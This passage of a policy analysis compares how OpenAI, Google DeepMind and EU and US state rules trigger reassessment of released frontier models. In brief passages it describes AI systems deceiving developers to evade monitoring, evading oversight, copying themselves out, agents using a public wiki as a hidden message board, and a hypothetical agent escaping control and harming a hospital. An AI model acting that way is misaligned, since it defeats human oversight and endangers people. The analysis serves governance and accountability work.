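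The Frontier Governance Framework has a narrower legal scope than the Preparedness Framework. It applies to models that meet the California law's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and OpenAI notes that its scope depends on legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold or geographic limit. The Frontier Governance Framework mostly concerns models that OpenAI has released to outside users. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model will get around its controls.

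#### The "reasonable grounds" test

For each covered model, OpenAI documents its risk assessment and safeguards in a Model Report. If the model is subject to the EU AI Act and OpenAI has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, it must reassess the model and update the report "as appropriate". The test follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI gives three examples of when it could apply:

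- Further training has materially changed the model's capabilities.
- The way people use the model, or the way OpenAI has built it into its own systems, materially increases the risk.
- A serious incident has occurred.

This is the broadest reassessment trigger in either OpenAI framework. The basis for accepting a model's risks includes its capabilities and its safeguards, so evidence that challenges the assessment of either could start a reassessment. The virology study that the Preparedness Framework's safeguards clause does not cover might qualify. OpenAI does not list it as an example, but the examples are only illustrative. A single jailbreak that staff patch in a day probably would not qualify, because one brief failure rarely undermines a whole risk assessment.

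The test still lacks a deadline and a named person to decide whether the grounds are reasonable. Anthropic's 30-day rule for some internal models has a deadline but generally does not cover field evidence about released models. OpenAI's test also does not apply to models covered only by the California law.

#### The six-monthly check

OpenAI does not state whether its six-monthly check on the Model Reports of its "most capable frontier models" covers models outside the EU's rules. Older models presumably drop out of the check once they are no longer among the most capable, even if many customers still use them.

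OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under criteria in the EU code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is the widest because it applies however well the safeguards work. Suppose OpenAI completes a Model Report in January, and in March attackers find a lasting way around the model's protections. If the model's capabilities are the same in July, the six-monthly check does not require an update. Only the "reasonable grounds" test could require one. OpenAI lists the exceptions right after the six-monthly check, and they make sense only there. If they also limited the "reasonable grounds" test, OpenAI could skip the update after a serious incident whenever the model had not changed,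 and the example of a serious incident would have little point.

The exception for an upcoming release depends on a planned launch, which may be delayed. Customers may also keep using the old model after the new one is released. A company that frequently releases models could rely on this exception repeatedly.

#### Lighter tests and recorded conditions

Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report, but it doesn't have to. Possible occasions include the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. This threshold is lower than the one for a full reassessment, since a possible change is enough, and the clause is not limited to models under EU law. A lighter evaluation could be a sensible response to a doubtful jailbreak report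 that doesn't yet justify months of work.

OpenAI records the conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may fail, drawing on recommendations from the SAG and, where available and appropriate, outside experts. One condition might be that a universal jailbreak goes unfixed for more than a week, in which case one that lasted a month would give the company a clear reason to reassess. OpenAI does not promise to publish the conditions, and it does not say that meeting one counts as "reasonable grounds". The people who monitor a model after release might not know which conditions its original assessors wrote down.

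OpenAI handles incidents under a separate response plan. It may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge its severity, contain it, look for the root cause and check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. They may write a retrospective if they see a need. OpenAI's description of the plan includes no step for checking whether an incident undermines the model's risk assessment, so the "reasonable grounds" test depends on someone noticing when one does.

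OpenAI will publish any material update to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. This is the framework's one firm deadline for publication. OpenAI also assesses the framework at least once every 12 months. Neither rule requires OpenAI to publish a new finding about a particular model.

### Who decides, and who gathers the evidence

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, has the final say on the SAG's recommendations. It also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. In the beta, the leadership was to consult the board about these appointments, but version 2 does not mention this.

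The leadership can also act without the SAG, which OpenAI states explicitly to make clear that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule is useful in an emergency because the chief executive can restrict a dangerous model without waiting for a recommendation. But the chief executive can also decide that a report of failing safeguards needs no review. OpenAI's promise to document the SAG's reasoning would not cover a decision made without the group.

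The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, but it first has to notice a problem. The beta made this easier by requiring the SAG's chair to share every case with the board. In version 2, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and has "visibility into processes", but it may have to ask for reports. Employees can raise concerns about breaches of the policy or about "its implementation". The second phrase is broad enough to cover a poor judgment that broke no rule. Anthropic's process for reporting suspected breaches probably does not cover such judgments.

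The Frontier Governance Framework assigns legal responsibilities to specific companies, but it is no clearer than the Preparedness Framework about who makes decisions. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work.

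The beta Preparedness Framework made the Preparedness team responsible for collecting the evidence needed for decisions. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Dent (2026) also relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, but the Financial Times did not withdraw it. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

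Both sides of the dispute accept that senior staff now handle the risk areas separately, but they disagree about whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since coming from Anthropic in February, has moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI's frameworks don't support TNW's argument that under the old structure a named team "owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold. In the beta, the team proposed changes and the leadership decided, and version 2 does not mention the team. The reorganization did not change the triggers or the decision-makers set out in the frameworks.

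The change could still matter in practice. A jailbreak that helps with both biology and hacking now concerns two groups, and someone has to combine their findings, which Jain could do because both groups report to her. TNW also gave the case for the change, which is that a central team's warnings can go unaddressed, while analysts who work beside the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the "Head of Preparedness" among those who can propose changes to it, but OpenAI's statement to TNW did not mention anyone in that job.

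### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On the day it denied disbanding the team, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but gave no date for the change. Axios reported that OpenAI was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023.

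OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text. Its *Safety* page lists no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November overview of its methods, has sections on research, deployment and incidents but none on a revised framework. Version 2 therefore seems to remain in force, and there are no new triggers to compare with it.

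Because of the delay, the framework has no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but when it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September 2026, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI can specify the safeguards in another document, but readers cannot tell from the framework what would satisfy the requirement.

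OpenAI has written more precise rules for training and testing than its frameworks contain for released models. Under a monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule specifies the triggering event, the standard of evidence, who decides, what they do and by when, while no clause on released models in either framework specifies all five.

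OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, may indicate how the Preparedness Framework will change. OpenAI argues that it should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its performance. It says it is "working on a framework to codify these practices", but does not say whether this is the rewritten Preparedness Framework.

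OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines include a reassessment trigger, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause all affected training runs. A member of another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and every senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI is to publish its findings once the investigation ends.

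This is much stronger than version 2's clause on failing safeguards. A problem that could invalidate the safety case is enough to trigger a response, and that response is a plan to pause the work, whereas version 2 requires only a review. The vetoes are hard to reconcile with the rule that the SAG cannot delay a decision, and it is unclear whether the chief executive could override one. So far the guidelines apply only to training. Extending them to released models would be harder for OpenAI, because pausing a released model cuts off paying customers, while pausing a training run delays a future product.

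## Google DeepMind's policy: material changes and unnamed governance bodies

Google kept its fixed testing intervals for less than nine months, a shorter time than Anthropic or OpenAI kept theirs. Since February 2025 the company has decided for itself when a model needs retesting, and since September 2025 its framework has not named the internal bodies that make the decisions. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still appears to be in force. Google DeepMind listed it as the latest version in late July, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) was still covering its features as news on 23 September.

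### The end of fixed intervals

In version 1.0, Google was "aiming to evaluate" its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. This was a target, and Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The compute interval was the widest of the three companies, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI.

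Google wanted its tests to give a warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute of a Critical Capability Level (CCL), its term for a capability level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If the CCL lay at 60 units, the warning had to come by 10. If a test at 9 units gave no warning, the next test would come at 54, just short of the CCL. Anthropic, with a similar buffer and a fourfold interval, would have tested the same model at 36 and had more time to prepare.

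Version 1.0 also described a limit that could have served as a precise reassessment trigger for released models. At one protection level, Google described safeguards that would keep the number of incidents below "a prespecified amount", so a higher count would have been clear evidence that the safeguards were failing. But Google offered the measures only as illustrations and did not commit to a reassessment if incidents exceeded the limit. It based the process in version 2.0 on this protection level but omitted the limit.

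In version 2.0, Google replaced both intervals with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It still wanted a warning whenever a model might reach a CCL before the next round of tests. But outsiders cannot tell how early that warning must come unless they know when the next round is due.

Version 2.0 had stronger provisions for what happens after a model's release. Google wrote that a model's safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models", and that it should periodically review whether its safeguards were working, using information such as misuse incidents. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described this as continuing to review and update both the safeguards and the safety case. Seven months later, Google changed "will" to "may" and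 removed the periodic review.

| Version | When Google tests a model again | Safety case after release | Named deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Every sixfold gain in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim | No rule on updates | None |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and after an exceptional gain | "Will be updated" | Three councils, as examples |
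| 3.0 (September 2025) | When a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | None |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, if Google also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk | "May be updated" | None |

### The two-part test

Under version 3.1, Google decides in four steps whether a model needs a full assessment:

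1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, it carries out a critical capability assessment, which combines tests for dangerous abilities with other evidence. It can skip this for a low-risk release, for instance to a few trusted testers.
2. After each round of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training run), it compares various versions of the model with the last version that had a full assessment. It looks at factors such as size and scores on general benchmarks.
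3. If a version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, Google considers whether the change could "materially undermine" its justification for accepting the model's risks. It may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to find out.
4. If it believes the change could do so, it carries out another critical capability assessment before releasing that version.

Version 3.0 of Google's framework required a further risk assessment whenever a model's performance improved materially, and the company explained that such a gain might mean its earlier justification no longer held. Version 3.1 turned this explanation into a second condition. If a new version of a model is much better at translation, Google can decide that the improvement does not affect its case for accepting the risk and so requires no further assessment, whereas under 3.0 the improvement alone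 would have required one.

In practice the difference may be small, because version 3.0 allowed Google to skip any step for which an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". The old duty ended once Google had released a more capable model. Version 3.1 has no such cutoff, so it still covers updates to older or smaller models.

The comparison in step 2 is well designed because Google measures each version against the last one it fully assessed, so small gains add up. Four updates that each add three points to a benchmark score count as a twelve-point gain. If Google compared each version only with the one before, it might never see a material change.

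Step 3 is weaker. Google's own example of a gain that would meet the test is a new version reaching a CCL that the previous one had not reached, but the full assessment is what is meant to determine that. The lighter tests could answer the question with little effort, but Google does not have to run them. A gain in one narrow field, such as virology, might barely show up in general benchmarks and so never reach step 3.

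The test also applies only when there is a new version to compare with the old one, so it does not cover a case where outsiders discover that a model already in use is far more capable than Google thought. Google says it manages risk before and after deployment "as appropriate", which permits a new assessment in such a case but does not require one.

### Alert thresholds that can move

Google sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each critical capability level (CCL). When a model crosses one, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL and analyze the risk. It then draws up a response plan, which usually means applying stronger protections. The framework sets no deadline for these steps. An alert also doesn't necessarily reopen the decision about the model that triggered it, since Google describes response plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL".

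If Google finds that the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold", which would normally mean raising it. For such a model, versions 2.0 and 3.0 instead offered the option of adding more capability assessments.

A false alarm can be a good reason to raise the alert threshold. If the threshold on a biology test is 60 percent and a model scores 65, experts may conclude that the test mostly covers textbook facts and reveals little about building a weapon. Raising the threshold to 80 percent would spare Google pointless investigations. But a later model that scored 75 percent would not trigger an alert, and Google would have no duty to look more closely. If the experts had misjudged the test, Google would have removed the warning that could have exposed their mistake.

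Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve response plans. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not include this requirement, and Google does not promise to disclose that it has moved a threshold.

### Where the duty begins after release

Under version 3.1, Google's assessments and safety cases for released models "may be updated" in light of monitoring, but any material change to a safety case "will be submitted" to an internal governance body for review.

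The duty therefore begins only after someone at Google has chosen to revise the safety case and the revision counts as material. If an incident undermines the safety case and nobody revises it, Google has not broken the clause. Even after a review, further updates only "might" follow. Google describes the process as a way to detect "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment", but it does not require any response when it finds them.

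The duty also excludes many models, because Google writes safety cases only for models that have reached a CCL. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for capabilities that could lead to "significant" but not severe harm. A model at a TCL needs a residual risk assessment before release but no safety case. Staff could later revise that assessment heavily without having to submit it for review. Models below both tiers need neither document, so if Google has underestimated one of them, it has no document to update under the clause.

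Google made a firmer commitment for one of the new TCLs, which concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this TCL if it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra protections, Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of such a model, taking high-risk uses inside the company into account. The duty applies even if the model has not changed and nothing has gone wrong, which makes it the closest thing in version 3.1 to the old fixed intervals. But Google has not specified how often it will carry out the assessments or promised to publish the results.

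### Reviewing the framework and telling governments

Google has a clearer trigger for reviewing its framework than for reassessing a model. It will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". This standard resembles one in the EU's code of practice. Version 3.0 had promised a yearly update rather than a yearly review. The change is defensible, because the earlier promise would have obliged Google to change the text even if it found nothing wrong.

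A serious incident could start this review, and Google would have to examine whether it had followed its own rules. It might then revise its thresholds or testing methods. But the text does not require Google to reconsider the model involved in the incident or to publish the review.

Google's aim of informing governments is weaker still, because it applies only if Google judges the risk from a model at a CCL to be "unmitigated and material", and if sharing the information would help make frontier AI safer. If Google quickly patched a dangerous jailbreak, it could reasonably regard the risk as mitigated and not tell any government.

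### Who decides

In version 3.1, the "appropriate governance function" can approve a low-risk release without a full assessment, decides whether the residual risk of other releases is acceptable, and reviews material updates to safety cases. Google does not identify this function. The new section on governance says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures, but it does not name any people or bodies.

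Version 2.0 was more specific, listing the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that might approve response plans. Google introduced the list with "such as" and joined the names with "and/or", so readers could not tell which council would handle a given case, although they knew where to direct questions. The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how Google was carrying out the framework.

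Outside the framework, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This forum is the most likely candidate for the governance function that accepts a model's risk before release, though Google does not equate the two. It is a less obvious candidate for reviewing a safety case months later, when there is no launch to approve. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which advises on long-term risks and opportunities. Google does not describe the council as deciding on individual models.

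A reorganization in 2026 made the framework's failure to name its governance bodies more important. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and be less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* added a concern about the team's access. Any effect on reassessments depends on whether the team monitors released models or advises the governance function, and the framework does not assign either task to a team.

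### The case for flexibility

Google's main argument is that the effort it devotes to a risk should match the risk's severity. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. Google also wants to avoid protections that needlessly restrict access and innovation, and it notes that some judgments will be subjective because the science of risk assessment is young.

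The argument against fixed intervals works well for new model versions, because such intervals can be wasteful when a developer releases many small updates and too slow when one round of post-training produces a large jump. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google looks for material changes when a post-training run ends, which may happen several times in three months. The argument is much less convincing for field evidence, because Google could commit to reviewing a model's safety case within a set time after a serious incident and still decide freely how to respond.

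*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, judged the new version a meaningful improvement overall. It praised the TCLs for addressing risks before they become severe and found the process easier to follow. But it called the governance section thin because Google does not explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticized Google for not defining the role of outside experts or explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm.

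The CCL and the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats differ mainly in whether the harm would be severe or significant. If Google places a model at the lower level, the TCL, it does not have to write a safety case, and it is then not required to bring later evidence against the model's safeguards to the governance function. The commentary suggested that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports, which would at least give outsiders a regular account of models already in use.

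## Trigger wording in the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

Among the outside rules that now apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only the European Union's code of practice requires a company to reassess a released model when new evidence undermines its case that the model is safe. California law requires companies to report serious incidents, and New York law will from January 2027, but neither law requires them to reconsider their decisions about the model.

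### The EU code: who signed it and when enforcement began

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the models' most powerful abilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns that duty into ten commitments on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

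A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission focuses on checking that it follows the Code. Other companies have to show compliance some other way and may face more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A signatory can withdraw at any time. It would still have to manage systemic risks under the Act, but the Code's specific triggers would no longer bind it.

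The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

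The Commission can now test models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In extreme cases it can recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the company before ordering such a measure, and can make any commitments the company offers there binding. A company that sees no reason to reassess a model may therefore have to defend that view to the Commission.

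### The duty to reassess a model

Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report also lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

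- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the means it has to act have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or access to new tools.
- The way people use the model, or the way companies build it into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
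- New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because much better testing methods now exist.

The same grounds require the company to carry out a full new risk assessment, not just edit the document. It must identify the risks, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable, though it may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add protections and assess the model again, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The company must therefore revisit both the capability determination and the safeguard determination.

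The first and last examples go beyond those in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but they apply to OpenAI because it signed the Code. An outside study that finds unexpected abilities in a model would fit the last example well. Because the Code refers to similar models, an attack carried out with one company's model can give its competitors a reason to reassess theirs.

The list does not mention jailbreaks, but the Code requires a safety margin to allow for people getting around safeguards. A jailbreak that exceeds this margin could count as evidence that the assessment was inaccurate or meet a condition the company wrote down in advance.

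The Code is more explicit about weakened safeguards in a separate rule on reviewing the whole framework. That rule sets the same yearly interval and "reasonable grounds" standard as Google's clause, and gives safeguards becoming materially less effective as an example of such grounds. The wording leaves a company some room to argue that a jailbreak calls for a review of the framework but not of the model, though that would be an odd result.

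#### Deadlines and deciders

The Code's main weakness is its deadline. A company should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish both the assessment and the update before it makes the change available. Otherwise, the only fixed limit is that the company must give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it internally. A four-month internal review would not break this rule, although the AI Office could argue that four months was unreasonable.

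The company is also the first to judge whether the grounds exist. It must allocate responsibility for risk across its board, executives and operational teams. The Code accepts, for example, an arrangement that includes an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. But the Code does not specify which of these people decides whether new evidence is serious enough to start a reassessment.

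Signatories do have to look for that evidence. They must monitor released models. They must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. A signatory generally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. This makes a problem harder to overlook, because an outsider may soon publish it.

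The public may still learn nothing about the reassessment itself. The company sends its full report to the AI Office, which treats it as confidential. The company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

#### The six-monthly rule

For its most capable models on the EU market, a signatory must also carry out a full risk assessment and then give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This requirement does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a reference model for every identified risk. These exceptions are much the same as those in OpenAI's six-monthly check.

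The first exception is narrower than OpenAI's version, which depends only on whether capabilities have materially changed. Under the Code, connecting an otherwise unchanged model to a new tool would end the exception. As in OpenAI's framework, the exceptions do not limit the duty to reassess when the justification has been undermined.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

The time allowed for a first incident report depends on the harm and starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

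| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, which includes a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

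The Code's definition of "resolved" connects incident reports with reassessment. A company has resolved an incident only once it has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to "assess and mitigate systemic risks related to it". This assessment may fall short of a full reassessment, but the four-weekly reports continue until the incident is resolved.

On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report. According to Cornelißen, the Commission's spokesman would not disclose when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed it on time. The report's existence also does not show that OpenAI reassessed the model involved.

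### California: report the incident, publish framework changes

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
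- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, so it can give early warning of a model's behavior. But none of the four kinds covers a universal jailbreak that has not yet led to serious harm.

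SB 53 requires the developer to report an incident, but not to reassess the model's capabilities, test its safeguards again or justify keeping the model in service. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so the public may not see them.

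SB 53 can still give a developer's own triggers legal force, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if it does not. If the framework commits the developer to a new assessment after a serious incident, skipping that assessment could break the law. A statement that the company "may" reassess is unenforceable, which gives companies a reason to keep their wording loose. The penalties also depend on which document a company uses to comply. Anthropic uses a framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of that policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

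SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework once a year. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days. The law also requires a justification for the change, so a company that removed a reassessment trigger from its SB 53 framework would probably have to explain why. Anthropic had no such duty when it dropped its 2023 clause on released models.

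The law also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, before releasing a new or substantially modified model, as the law firm Goodwin describes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Neither duty covers new evidence about a released model that the developer has not changed.

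### New York: a shorter deadline from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its final amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The Act brings New York's rules closer to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described the 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. On that wording, a developer that takes three weeks to decide whether an event qualifies still has 72 hours to report it. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, reproduces the Act's list of what the report must contain, which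 matches California's. The list does not include a new assessment of the model, so New York's rule, like California's, only creates a duty to report.

### One incident, three sets of deadlines

Suppose an AI agent running on a released model escapes its operator's control and breaks into the computers of a hospital in the EU, and a patient dies as a result. On 11 January 2027 the developer learns what happened and determines that it is a critical safety incident. If all three sets of rules apply, these reports are due:

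| Latest date | What the developer owes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Alert to a suitable authority, if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California |
| 14 January | Incident report | New York |
| 16 January | First incident report | EU |
| 26 January | Incident report | California |
| 13 February | Update, if the incident is unresolved | EU |
| 30 April | Final report, if the developer resolves the incident on 1 March | EU |

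The first report to the EU is due within five days because the incident includes a serious cybersecurity breach. That report would presumably also cover the death, which has a ten-day reporting limit. The February date assumes that the developer files its first report on the last permitted day.

The table gives no date for the reassessment. The Code lists such an incident as an example of grounds for a new assessment, which the developer must finish in a "reasonable" time. The incident sets no fixed deadline for approving the updated Model Report, so the developer could approve it in June without missing one. If it approves the update on 12 March, it must give the AI Office access by 19 March.

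The six-monthly rule is only a partial backstop. If the developer last reported to the AI Office on 1 October 2026, its next report is due by 1 April 2027. But the developer could skip that report if the model had not changed, or if it planned to release a more capable model within a month.

### The White House commitments

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the president's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The auditors are to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs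 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), which is broad enough to include checking whether a company reassesses its models after an incident. The announced goals do not require a company to reopen a determination, but the control standards due in January could.

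## Three hypothetical findings run through the three policies

The simplest way to compare the three companies' current policies is to apply each one to the same facts. The facts here are invented. A company releases a model on day 0, and then one of three things happens:

- Finding A, the jailbreak. On day 60, outside testers show that a universal jailbreak defeats the model's biology safeguards on 70 of 100 test requests. The company repairs the flaw on day 70.
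- Finding B, the novice study. In the company's own trial before release, 5 of 30 novices using the model planned a harmless stand-in for a dangerous lab procedure, against 3 of 30 using only a search engine. An outside study with longer sessions gets 12 of 30 against 3 of 30.
- Finding C, the rival's release. Another developer releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half of dangerous requests. The company's own stop 95 percent.

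In the jailbreak and rival-release scenarios, the company had judged that its model was over its biology threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. In the novice-study scenario, it had judged that the model was just below every threshold, so it never had to show that any safeguards were sufficient.

All three companies have also signed the EU code, which could require a reassessment after the jailbreak or the study. The table includes that requirement only where OpenAI repeats it in its own framework.

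| Finding | Company | Clause that applies | Standard of evidence | Who decides | What must follow | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Jailbreak | Anthropic | ASL-3 minimum; Risk Report | None for jailbreaks | Chief executive and RSO | Keep ASL-3 protections; discuss how well they work | Next Risk Report | That discussion, perhaps redacted |
| A. Jailbreak | OpenAI | Failing safeguards; "reasonable grounds" test for EU models | "Reasonable evidence"; "reasonable grounds" | Nobody named for the trigger; then SAG and chief executive | Validate the evidence and review the safeguards | None | Nothing required |
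| A. Jailbreak | Google | Updates after release | None to start; "material" for a review | Unnamed governance function | Nothing, unless staff materially revise the safety case | None | Nothing required |
| B. Novice study | Anthropic | ASL-3 minimum; Risk Report | Model can "significantly help" novices | Chief executive and RSO | ASL-3 protections, if the model has that ability | Next Risk Report | The evidence and the remaining risk |
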